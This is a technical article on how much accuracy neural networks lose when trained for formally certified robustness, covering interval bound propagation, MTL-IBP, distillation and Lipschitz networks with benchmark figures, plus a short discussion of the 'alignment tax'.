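# Measuring What a Formally Certified Safety Guarantee Costs in Capability

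## What is a certified safety constraint, and what does its price mean?

A certified safety constraint is a requirement on an AI system's behaviour, together with a mathematical proof that the system meets it. The requirement might be that no small change to a photograph can alter the label an image classifier gives it, or that a controller never steers a machine into a forbidden state. Researchers have built neural networks with such proofs for roughly a decade. Most perform worse at their ordinary tasks than networks without a proof, and this loss of performance is the price of the guarantee.

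Image classifiers are a well-measured example. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained one seven-layer network in several ways on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. After ordinary training, the network labelled 91.27% of the test photographs correctly. They also trained it so that a program could later prove its answers stable when each colour value changes by at most 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. This version labelled 78.82% correctly, which means about 1,245 more mistakes on the 10,000 unaltered test photographs. In return, the program proved for 64.41% of the photographs that the network gives the right label and keeps it under every such change.

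### What the proof covers

The specification is the exact statement that the proof establishes, including the set of inputs it covers. For the CIFAR-10 network the statement is local robustness. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, define it, in slightly different symbols, for a photograph x with true label y:

> for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x′) = y

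The specification requires that y remain the class with the highest score fⱼ for every image x′ that differs from x by no more than ε. The number ε is the perturbation radius, the largest change the specification covers. It must be stated with a norm, which is a way of measuring the distance between two images. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change in any single value, so at ε = 2/255 (taking full brightness as 1) all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph may change at once, each by up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance. Changing every value by 2 steps gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.43, but an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 also allows images in which a single value has changed by nearly half the brightness range. Because the two norms cover different sets of images, a radius in one cannot be converted into an equivalent radius in the other.

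There are too many cases to test one by one. Even counting only changes in whole steps, one photograph has up to 5³⁰⁷² permitted variants, a number with more than two thousand digits. A certificate must cover all of them at once, so it is either a proof that the specification holds or a bound from a method that cannot err on the unsafe side.

Mao and colleagues give a toy example of a network whose output is 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU of the sum lies between 0 and 2, and the output also lies between 0 and 2. These three steps of arithmetic prove that the output is never negative for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. This technique, interval bound propagation, also works on full-sized networks, but it doesn't account for how quantities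 depend on each other. For example, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) is always zero, but intervals give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], which is too wide to prove even that the result stays above −½.

Interval arithmetic is therefore a sound but incomplete verifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a method as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible answers from a verifier, which are proved, counterexample found, and inconclusive. Given enough time, a complete verifier never returns "inconclusive". Complete verifiers split a hard problem into easier pieces until they can solve each one. But the exact problem is NP-hard, as Kaulen and colleagues note, and the running time can become very long, so in practice researchers set a time limit. Mao and colleagues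 allowed 1,000 seconds per image. If a complete verifier reaches the limit before finishing, its result is also inconclusive.

### Clean, certified and adversarial accuracy

Clean accuracy, also called natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves stable within the radius. Adversarial accuracy is the share that stays correct under the attacks that have been tried, where an attack is a search for an x′ within the radius that the network mislabels.

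The goal is to measure true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that no permitted change can make it misclassify. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on this share because the verifier may fail to find a proof. An attack may also fail to find a harmful image, so adversarial accuracy can overstate the share, and *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) treats it as an upper bound. For the certified CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy is 64.41% and adversarial accuracy is 67.69%, so the true value is known to within about three points.

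Networks from adversarial training are much harder to verify. This method trains on perturbed images found by an attack, which gives robustness in tests but no proof. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, such a network reached 88.67% clean and 72.41% adversarial accuracy at the same radius. Its certified accuracy was about zero, as the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within the time limit. The network may well be more robust than the certified one, but nobody can show that it is. Certified training instead lowers a provable bound on the worst-case loss, or a close substitute for that bound, which makes the network easier to verify.

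A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from showing that it is correct. If a classifier confidently mistakes a lorry for a ship, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers have the true labels for a test set, and they count an image towards certified accuracy only if the predicted label is also correct. A classifier in use receives unlabelled photographs, and for these the certificate guarantees only stability. For example, a program that answers "cat" to every picture is trivially stable at any radius, but it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images.

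### Deterministic, probabilistic and conditional guarantees

The proofs described so far are deterministic. If the method is sound and the software has no bugs, the certified statement is true of that network on that input.

Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. The method makes many copies of an image with random noise added, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer, along with a radius that grows with that answer's margin. Because the result comes from a finite sample, the certificate can be wrong, with a probability that the user fixes in advance. If the user accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per image, around ten of ten thousand certificates may be false, with no indication of which ones. The user can set a stricter error rate, but Brau and colleagues point out that more confidence requires more computation.

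Other guarantees depend on a model of the environment. An engineer might prove that a warehouse robot never hits a shelf, assuming a certain braking force and floor grip. If someone spills oil, the proof is still valid, but the grip assumption no longer holds and the robot may hit the shelf. Guarantees for agents that act over time often depend on a model in this way. For example, a shield uses a model of what each action will do to block or replace unsafe actions. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent maximises reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. This guarantee is weaker still, because it applies to the average over runs and not to every run.

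These differences matter when comparing how much accuracy is lost to certification. A deterministic proof and a probabilistic one at the same radius provide different guarantees, so it would be odd to call one a better trade merely because it loses fewer points of accuracy.

### The price as a subtraction

The price of a guarantee is a difference in performance:

> price = U(comparison model) − U(certified system)

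U is some measure of performance on a stated task, and the comparison model, often called the baseline, is the uncertified system one might have used instead. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on how each term is chosen. All the figures in the table come from the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, and the certified network in each row was trained with the same method, MTL-IBP, which combines a loss on attacked images with an interval bound on the worst-case loss.

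| Comparison model | Task | Measure | Radius (ℓ∞) | Price in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 12.45 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 9.85 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Adversarial accuracy | 2/255 | 4.72 |
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 8/255 | 36.99 |
| Ordinary training | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Clean accuracy | 0.1 | 0.32 |

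One could truthfully report a price of a third of a point or of 37 points. The digits result is striking because its radius is about thirteen times the 2/255 in the first row. The comparison in the third row is slightly less reliable because the benchmark uses different attacks on the two kinds of network, though it describes the attacks as similar in strength. If the measure were certified accuracy, the price at 2/255 would be about −64 points, because the verifier proved almost nothing about the adversarially trained network.

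The measured loss of accuracy depends on the comparison network. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a certified network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this student reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 9.46 points below the teacher's, which is the comparison they make, and 12.06 points below that of the ordinary network in Mao and colleagues' benchmark. Both figures are valid, but the first measures the accuracy lost by requiring a proof when the alternative is already robust in tests, while the second measures the accuracy lost to robustness and proof together.

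The certified system is also a choice. Training methods of this kind have a setting that shifts weight between clean and certified accuracy, so each method produces a family of networks. The networks worth considering form the Pareto front, where neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. The capability lost to certification differs from point to point along this front.

### "Alignment tax" and "safety tax"

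People who work on AI safety already had a name for this sort of cost, "alignment tax". The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between the most competent AI one could have and the AI that reliably tries to do what one wants, or "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Yudkowsky had made a similar comparison without the term in *aligning adds time*, a page now on the Alignment Forum. It measures the cost as the extra time a careful project needs compared with one that cuts every corner, when both have the same ideas and similar computing power. It proposes that the careful project will need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less.

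Later usage was looser. On LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page, the tax can mean extra developer time, extra computation or lower performance, and is also called a "safety tax". Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separated the effort of aligning a model, the delay before release, and the "performance tax", a drop in capability relative to an unaligned baseline. Leike also proposed expressing the performance tax as the extra computation the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the baseline's score. By this measure, a model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%.

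Work on language models mostly uses the performance tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) similarly defines a safety tax on reasoning as the drop relative to the base model. Both are the subtraction given above, with the model before safety training as the comparison. A loss is not guaranteed, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition. Anthropic's early models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on some standard language tests after training on human feedback than before, according to results quoted in *pop culture alignment research and taxes*.

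These definitions don't specify what safety the model gains. In them, "safe" describes a model that has been through a certain training procedure, and how safe it became is scored separately on a different set of prompts. The survey describes how Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that the dataset with better safety results also did more damage to general ability. It is hard even to discuss whether the extra safety was worth the extra damage, because nobody can state which behaviours that dataset ruled out that the other did not.

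The specification of a certified constraint names the property, the norm and the radius, and the certified accuracy gives the share of test cases on which the proof succeeded. Two people can therefore agree on what a guarantee of stability at 8/255 provides, even if they disagree about whether it is worth losing 37 points of accuracy. A weaker guarantee, stability at 2/255, lowers accuracy by about 12 points. A precisely stated guarantee may still not be worth having. A photograph taken through a dirty lens can easily differ from the clean one by more than 2 intensity steps in some pixel, and the 2/255 certificate does not cover that case.

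## How much accuracy does training for provable robustness cost?

The 12- and 37-point losses on CIFAR-10 arise during certified training. For standard ReLU networks, the most successful methods all build on interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval arithmetic used to prove that the toy network's output is non-negative.

### Interval bound propagation, layer by layer

IBP became a practical way to train large networks with the work of Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. For each training image, the method follows a box that contains every permitted variant of the image. The box has a centre μ and a radius r for each value. At the input, the centre is the image itself and every radius is ε. A linear layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W and adds constants b, and it changes the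 box as follows:

> new μ = Wμ + b
>
> new r = |W| r

Here |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The centre moves exactly as a single image would. The constants shift the box without widening it, while every weight, whether positive or negative, adds to the radius.

The next step is a ReLU. Its output never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of each interval, μ − r and μ + r, gives the ends of the new interval. An interval from 1 to 3 stays the same, one from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3, and one from −3 to −1 becomes the single value 0. The same two operations repeat until the last layer.

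At the end, each class has an interval of possible scores. Suppose that for a photograph of a cat, a two-class network's cat score lies between 2 and 5 and its dog score between 0 and 1. The worst case pairs the lowest cat score with the highest dog score. The cat score is still higher by 1, which certifies the prediction. If the dog interval reached up to 3, the worst-case margin would be −1 and the method could not certify the prediction, even if no single image produced both extremes.

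Training feeds these worst-case scores into the usual loss, cross-entropy. With two classes this loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the lead of the correct class. A worst-case lead of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, and a deficit of 1 gives 1.31. No permitted variant of the image can have a higher loss, so by lowering this one number training lowers a ceiling on all of them. Gowal and colleagues minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss:

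> L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

In this formula, ℓ is cross-entropy, y is the true label, z holds the scores on the clean image and ẑ the worst-case scores. During training, κ fell from 1 to ½ while ε rose from zero to its target. The bounds are quick to compute. On a small digit classifier, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training.

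### Where the slack comes from

These rules are exact on the toy network 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), because the true outputs fill the whole interval from 0 to 2 that the method computes.

Slack appears when a network uses the same quantity twice. In the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), each of the two neurons has centre ½ and radius ½, and the next layer gives them weights 1 and −1. The centres cancel, but the radii add to 1 because they are multiplied by |W|, which turns the −1 into 1. Real networks reuse every input thousands of times, and Mao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers.

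Gowal and colleagues removed some of this slack at the last layer. For example, if the cat score is h + ½ and the dog score is h, where h lies between 0 and 1, the cat score is always ½ higher. But computing a separate interval for each score allows a cat score of ½ and a dog score of 1. Subtracting the formulas before computing any interval cancels h and gives the correct margin of ½.

Training itself causes most of the remaining accuracy loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval bounds certified 31.56% of the test images for Gowal and colleagues' IBP-trained network. An exact solver that uses far more computation, run with a time limit, raised this only to 32.04%. Training had produced weights for which crude interval bounds are nearly exact. Few functions have that property, and restricting the network to them lowers its accuracy.

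### Methods that relax the intervals

Later methods are designed to restrict the network less while keeping it verifiable. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the intermediate layers but bounds the final output with a linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines. The lines preserve information about how the output depends on the input, so some opposing changes can cancel.

SABR runs an attack to find a harmful variant of the image, then applies IBP to a small box around that variant rather than the full box. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, the small box's radius was a tenth of the full training radius for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and seven tenths at 8/255. TAPS splits the network in two, using intervals in the first part and an attack in the second. Intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and attacks underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's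 small box.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, introduced along with two close relatives, simply adds the two kinds of loss:

> L = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP

L_adv is the loss on an attacked image, and L_IBP is the worst-case loss computed from intervals. Training is purely adversarial at α = 0 and becomes IBP at α = 1. A small α can still have a large effect because L_IBP can be huge. If L_adv is 0.4 and L_IBP is 20, then α = 0.01 gives a total of about 0.6, about a third of which comes from L_IBP. Mao and colleagues used α = 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues found that their three losses and a carefully tuned SABR all performed similarly, so the exact method seems to matter less than being able to set the balance between the two losses.

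The loss in SABR, TAPS or MTL-IBP is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificate is just as strong, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately, but the verifier needs to be more powerful. For Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at 2/255, intervals alone certify 0.62% of the test images, CROWN-IBP bounds certify 23.31%, and a complete verifier certifies 64.41%. For the network trained with plain IBP, intervals alone certify 54.22%, and the complete verifier adds less than two percentage points.

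### The loss of accuracy on five benchmarks

The table shows Mao and colleagues' results for plain IBP and MTL-IBP, with the same seven-layer design throughout. The comparison model is the ordinary network. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and radius (ℓ∞) | Ordinary training, clean (%) | Certified training | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Price in points |
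|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | IBP | 98.87 | 98.26 | 0.63 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | MTL-IBP | 99.18 | 98.37 | 0.32 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | IBP | 98.54 | 93.80 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | MTL-IBP | 98.74 | 93.90 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 23.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 12.45 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 42.76 |
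| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.99 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | IBP | 26.77 | 19.82 | 21.19 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 27.73 | 11.99 |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, switching from IBP to MTL-IBP nearly halves the loss in clean accuracy and certifies 8 points more of the test set. About half of IBP's loss there was therefore due to the training method. At 8/255, MTL-IBP improves clean accuracy by about 6 points but barely improves certified accuracy. The other methods in the benchmark, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS and STAPS, all have clean accuracy between 48% and 53% at 8/255, and none certifies more than 35.34% of the test set.

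Training for provable robustness lowers accuracy on TinyImageNet by 12 percentage points, a quarter of the ordinary network's accuracy. On MNIST the loss is less than one point, but an ordinary digit classifier makes so few errors that even a third of a point is a large relative increase in errors.

Most of these differences are much larger than the random variation between training runs. Over three runs with different random seeds, MTL-IBP averaged 78.91% clean accuracy at 2/255 and 53.72% at 8/255, so the loss of clean accuracy at 8/255 could be half a percentage point larger than the table shows. Tuning affects the results more. Mao and colleagues chose their settings to maximise certified accuracy and treated gains in clean accuracy as a bonus, and Kaulen and colleagues later found better settings for most of these methods.

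### Why accuracy falls

A network with small interval bounds must have small weights, few cancellations, or neurons that stay switched off. Each of these limits the functions the network can compute, so certified training is a strong form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler functions).

Mao and colleagues measured this pressure with a metric called propagation tightness. They replaced the network near each image with a linear approximation, then divided the true radius of the output by the radius that intervals give. Suppose one neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The x₁ terms cancel, leaving 2x₂. If both inputs have radius 1, the true radius is 2 and the interval radius is 4, so the tightness is ½. A tightness near 1 means that the network has almost no such cancellation left.

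At the small radii (0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10), methods that produced less tight networks had steadily higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. IBP evidently made networks far simpler than they need to be for a modern verifier to certify them. This pattern did not hold at the larger radii, where all the networks were much tighter and methods with similar tightness could differ widely in certified accuracy.

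A comparison of six methods shows only a correlation, since the methods differ in other ways too. De Palma and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only α, the weight on the interval loss. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell steadily as α rose. Certified accuracy under a complete verifier could rise at first and then fall, so beyond some point increasing α lowered both. The best balance for MTL-IBP lay between α = 0.001 and 0.01 at a radius of 2/255, and around 0.5 at 8/255. This explains much of why the drop in accuracy triples between the two radii, since the larger radius needs far more weight on the interval loss, which lowers accuracy.

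Inactive neurons are a more doubtful explanation for the lost accuracy. A ReLU whose whole input interval is negative outputs exactly 0, so it passes no uncertainty on to the next layer. Switching neurons off is therefore an easy way for training to shrink the bounds, but a neuron that is off for an image contributes nothing to classifying it. Shi and colleagues had found that IBP systematically switches neurons off, and many researchers took this to be harmful. Mao and colleagues later measured the share of neurons active on clean images, which is about 43% for an ordinary MNIST network. At radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP and were still more accurate. At 0.3 they kept more neurons active than at 0.1, while IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius. Having few active neurons is therefore not harmful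 in itself, but accuracy seems to suffer when a task needs more active neurons than training can keep, and a neuron that is off for every image is hard to reactivate.

Certified training also reduces the number of unstable neurons, which switch on or off somewhere inside the box. Complete verifiers split the problem at these neurons, so having fewer of them makes the proof faster. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, between 0.97% and 1.26% of neurons are unstable in the IBP network, compared with 1.53% to 3.42% in the MTL-IBP network. The MTL-IBP network is more accurate but harder to verify. Even so, almost all of its neurons behave linearly across the whole box.

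### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, attribute the large drop in IBP's clean accuracy to its loose bounds. If they are right, tighter bounds should reduce the drop, since training would no longer have to simplify the network just to compensate for loose ones.

Training with tighter bounds often doesn't improve certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 21.78% to 32.04% using the crudest bounds available, although a tighter method by Wong and colleagues remained ahead at 2/255. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds than IBP, certifies 2.7 points less than IBP at 8/255 but 1.1 points more at 2/255 and 2.3 points more on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues write that tighter relaxations consistently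 do worse than IBP-based training. CROWN-IBP does do worse than MTL-IBP on all five benchmarks, but the evidence against tighter bounds is weaker when the comparison is with plain IBP.

The leading explanation is that tighter relaxations make good weights harder to find. Training takes many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, and this works best when the loss changes smoothly. Mao and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth, and Jovanović and colleagues, who found that they make it discontinuous and overly sensitive to the weights. For example, a common linear relaxation bounds the ReLU from below with either y = 0 or y = x, whichever encloses the smaller area. For inputs between −1 and 0.99, it uses y = 0, whose lowest value is 0. If a tiny change in the weights widens that range to between −1 and 1.01, it uses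 y = x, whose lowest value is −1. The interval bound is 0 for both ranges.

On this account, better networks with tight bounds may well exist, but training fails to find them. Some evidence supports this. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) cites recent work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions. Researchers have also tried smoothing the loss to make the search easier, but according to Mao and colleagues, the crude box relaxation still works best for training.

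A related assumption is that a training loss should match the true worst-case loss as closely as possible, which SABR and TAPS both aimed to do. *Expressive Losses* tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 images held out from training. De Palma and colleagues trained networks with five values of α at each radius, then estimated the worst-case loss on 100 images with a complete verifier, allowing 15 seconds for each rival class. The networks whose training loss came closest to the estimate were not the best, judged by the sum of the clean loss and the estimated worst-case loss. The best networks had training losses above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The 2/255 result is stronger because the estimate is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a training loss above it must be too high, while one below it could be about right.

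### Learning from a robust teacher

The main advance of 2026 is distillation, in which the certified network learns to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, uses a teacher with the same design as the student and compares their features, which are the activations just before the last layer. It penalises differences between the teacher's features on the clean image and the student's features, both on attacked images and at the ends of the interval bounds on the student's features. The rest of the loss is CC-IBP, which is similar to MTL-IBP but mixes the scores before computing the loss.

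Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, compares only the final probabilities. It replaces the adversarial term of MTL-IBP with a measure of how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image differ from the teacher's on the clean one. This gives training a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the new term is lowest when the student's cat score exceeds its dog score by ln 9, or about 2.2. In ordinary adversarial training, a larger gap always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

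The prices below again use the ordinary networks of Mao and colleagues for comparison. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs.

| Dataset and radius (ℓ∞) | Method | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Price in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 | 64.43 | 9.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 12.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 | 35.05 | 36.09 |
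| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 | 37.58 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 | 27.61 | 4.10 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 28.19 | 7.90 |

CC-Dist matches MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 and loses almost 3 points less clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the drop in clean accuracy shrinks from 12 points to 4, but distillation accounts for only part of that improvement. De Palma's own CC-IBP network reached 41.31% clean accuracy there without a teacher, so distillation added about two and a half points. The rest of the improvement reflects differences in code and tuning.

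Which of the two methods is better depends on how much one values certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues also compared them using the same teacher, code and verifier, and measured certified accuracy at 2/255 of 59.80% for CC-Dist and 65.20% for AD-CERT. This comparison probably understates CC-Dist, because they ran both methods with the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's published CC-Dist network scores nearly five points higher than theirs.

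The teachers are not always as hard to verify as the benchmark's near-zero figures suggest. De Palma's verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% for the TinyImageNet teacher. The benchmark used only ten images per network, and a network certifiable on 17% of images would have none of its ten certified about one time in seven.

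Training for provable robustness still greatly reduces accuracy on harder data. On 1,000-class ImageNet with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues' ordinary network classified 51.16% of images correctly in 2018, while their IBP network classified 15.96% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 6.13% at 1/255. CC-Dist, with a different network design, now reaches 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy, while its adversarially trained teacher reaches about 40% clean accuracy.

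At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, eight years of work on IBP have raised certified accuracy only from 32.04% to 35.84%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this radius, because networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change do better.

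## Do Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing cost less?

An L-Lipschitz network is built so that moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. If two photographs are 0.1 apart, for example, a 1-Lipschitz network gives them lists of class scores that are at most 0.1 apart. Randomized smoothing achieves a similar limit by adding noise to the input of an ordinary network. Both methods usually certify ℓ2 distances, whereas the interval methods above certify ℓ∞ distances. On full-size photographs, smoothing loses much less accuracy than Lipschitz networks do, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

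### Layers that cannot amplify a change

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and ReLU has a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network, but the bound is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, although the two layers together leave every input unchanged and have a true constant of 1. This error compounds with depth. Designers avoid most of it by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so each linear layer has a constant of 1.

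Once L is known, the certificate takes one line of arithmetic. Brau and colleagues give it for the ℓ2 norm as:

> certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

The √2 covers the worst case, in which a change to the image lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by equal amounts. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives a photograph a cat score of 0.70 and a dog score of 0.40, with all other classes lower. The lead is 0.30, so the certified radius is 0.30/√2, or about 0.21. That is enough for the standard test radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) but not for 72/255 (about 0.28). Computing the certified radius takes one run of the network and no separate verifier.

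A large lead is not evidence that a network is robust if its Lipschitz constant is unknown. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues measured a lead of 10.2 for an ordinary 56-layer network, but changing the image by a distance of no more than about 0.07 eliminated that lead. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, and a radius of that size requires a lead of only 0.34.

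### What the constraint rules out

Dividing all the scores of an L-Lipschitz network by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions, but it also shrinks the top class's lead over the others, so the certificates remain tiny. Accuracy falls because the network must be trained to have leads large enough to certify. The lead can grow by at most √2 per unit of distance from the decision boundary, and layers that preserve length cannot magnify a faint detail, such as the texture that separates two breeds of dog, into a large difference in score. Training therefore has to favour coarser features that survive a change of the required size. The temperature, a setting in the training loss, controls how strongly it does so. Brau and colleagues note that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy further.

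The choice of activation can restrict the network further. ReLU discards negative values, which shortens the vector, and a plain stack of 1-Lipschitz ReLU layers cannot reproduce even the absolute-value function at full slope. Designers often replace ReLU with operations that preserve length, such as sorting values in small groups. Suitable 1-Lipschitz designs can provably approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues describe the question as open for functions with several outputs, which classifiers need.

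Ordinary attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no Lipschitz constant. An attention layer multiplies parts of its input together to compute a weight for each part, then applies those weights to the same input. Products become more sensitive to small changes as the numbers grow. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases x² by 0.21, while raising it from 100 to 100.1 increases x² by about 20. Researchers have tried replacing the product with a squared distance, but the resulting Lipschitz constant grows as the input sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

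### LipNeXt and its predecessors

Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, which kept most Lipschitz networks small for years. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces that computation. Earlier methods typically rebuilt each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step. LipNeXt instead applies a small rotation to the existing matrix, approximates that rotation with a few matrix multiplications, and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data. It also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions in an image, with shifts that move some values one position over. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

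The table compares LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with some earlier models that Hu and colleagues list. None was trained on extra data. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
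| SLL (2023) | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

Over five years, clean accuracy rose by about 10 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 12. The larger LipNeXt is 6 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, though the two networks differ in design. Progress at 108/255 is less clear, since AOL still has the highest certified accuracy there, but with clean accuracy 13 points lower. The larger LipNeXt also has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues saw certified accuracy fall as they enlarged the network further. They attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, which they countered with synthetic training images.

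On ImageNet the loss in accuracy is much larger. Hu and colleagues trained two versions of their model with two billion parameters each, one for a test radius of 36/255 and one for a radius of 1, which is about seven times as large. The first reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy, and the second reached 41.0% and 22.4%. An earlier model, LiResNet, reached 45.6% and 35.0% at the smaller radius but only 18.8% and 14.2% at radius 1.

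Accuracy improves slowly as networks grow. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide, and so roughly sixteen times as large, raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Gains from depth leveled off earlier, and going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 points of certified accuracy. On the full dataset, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1.

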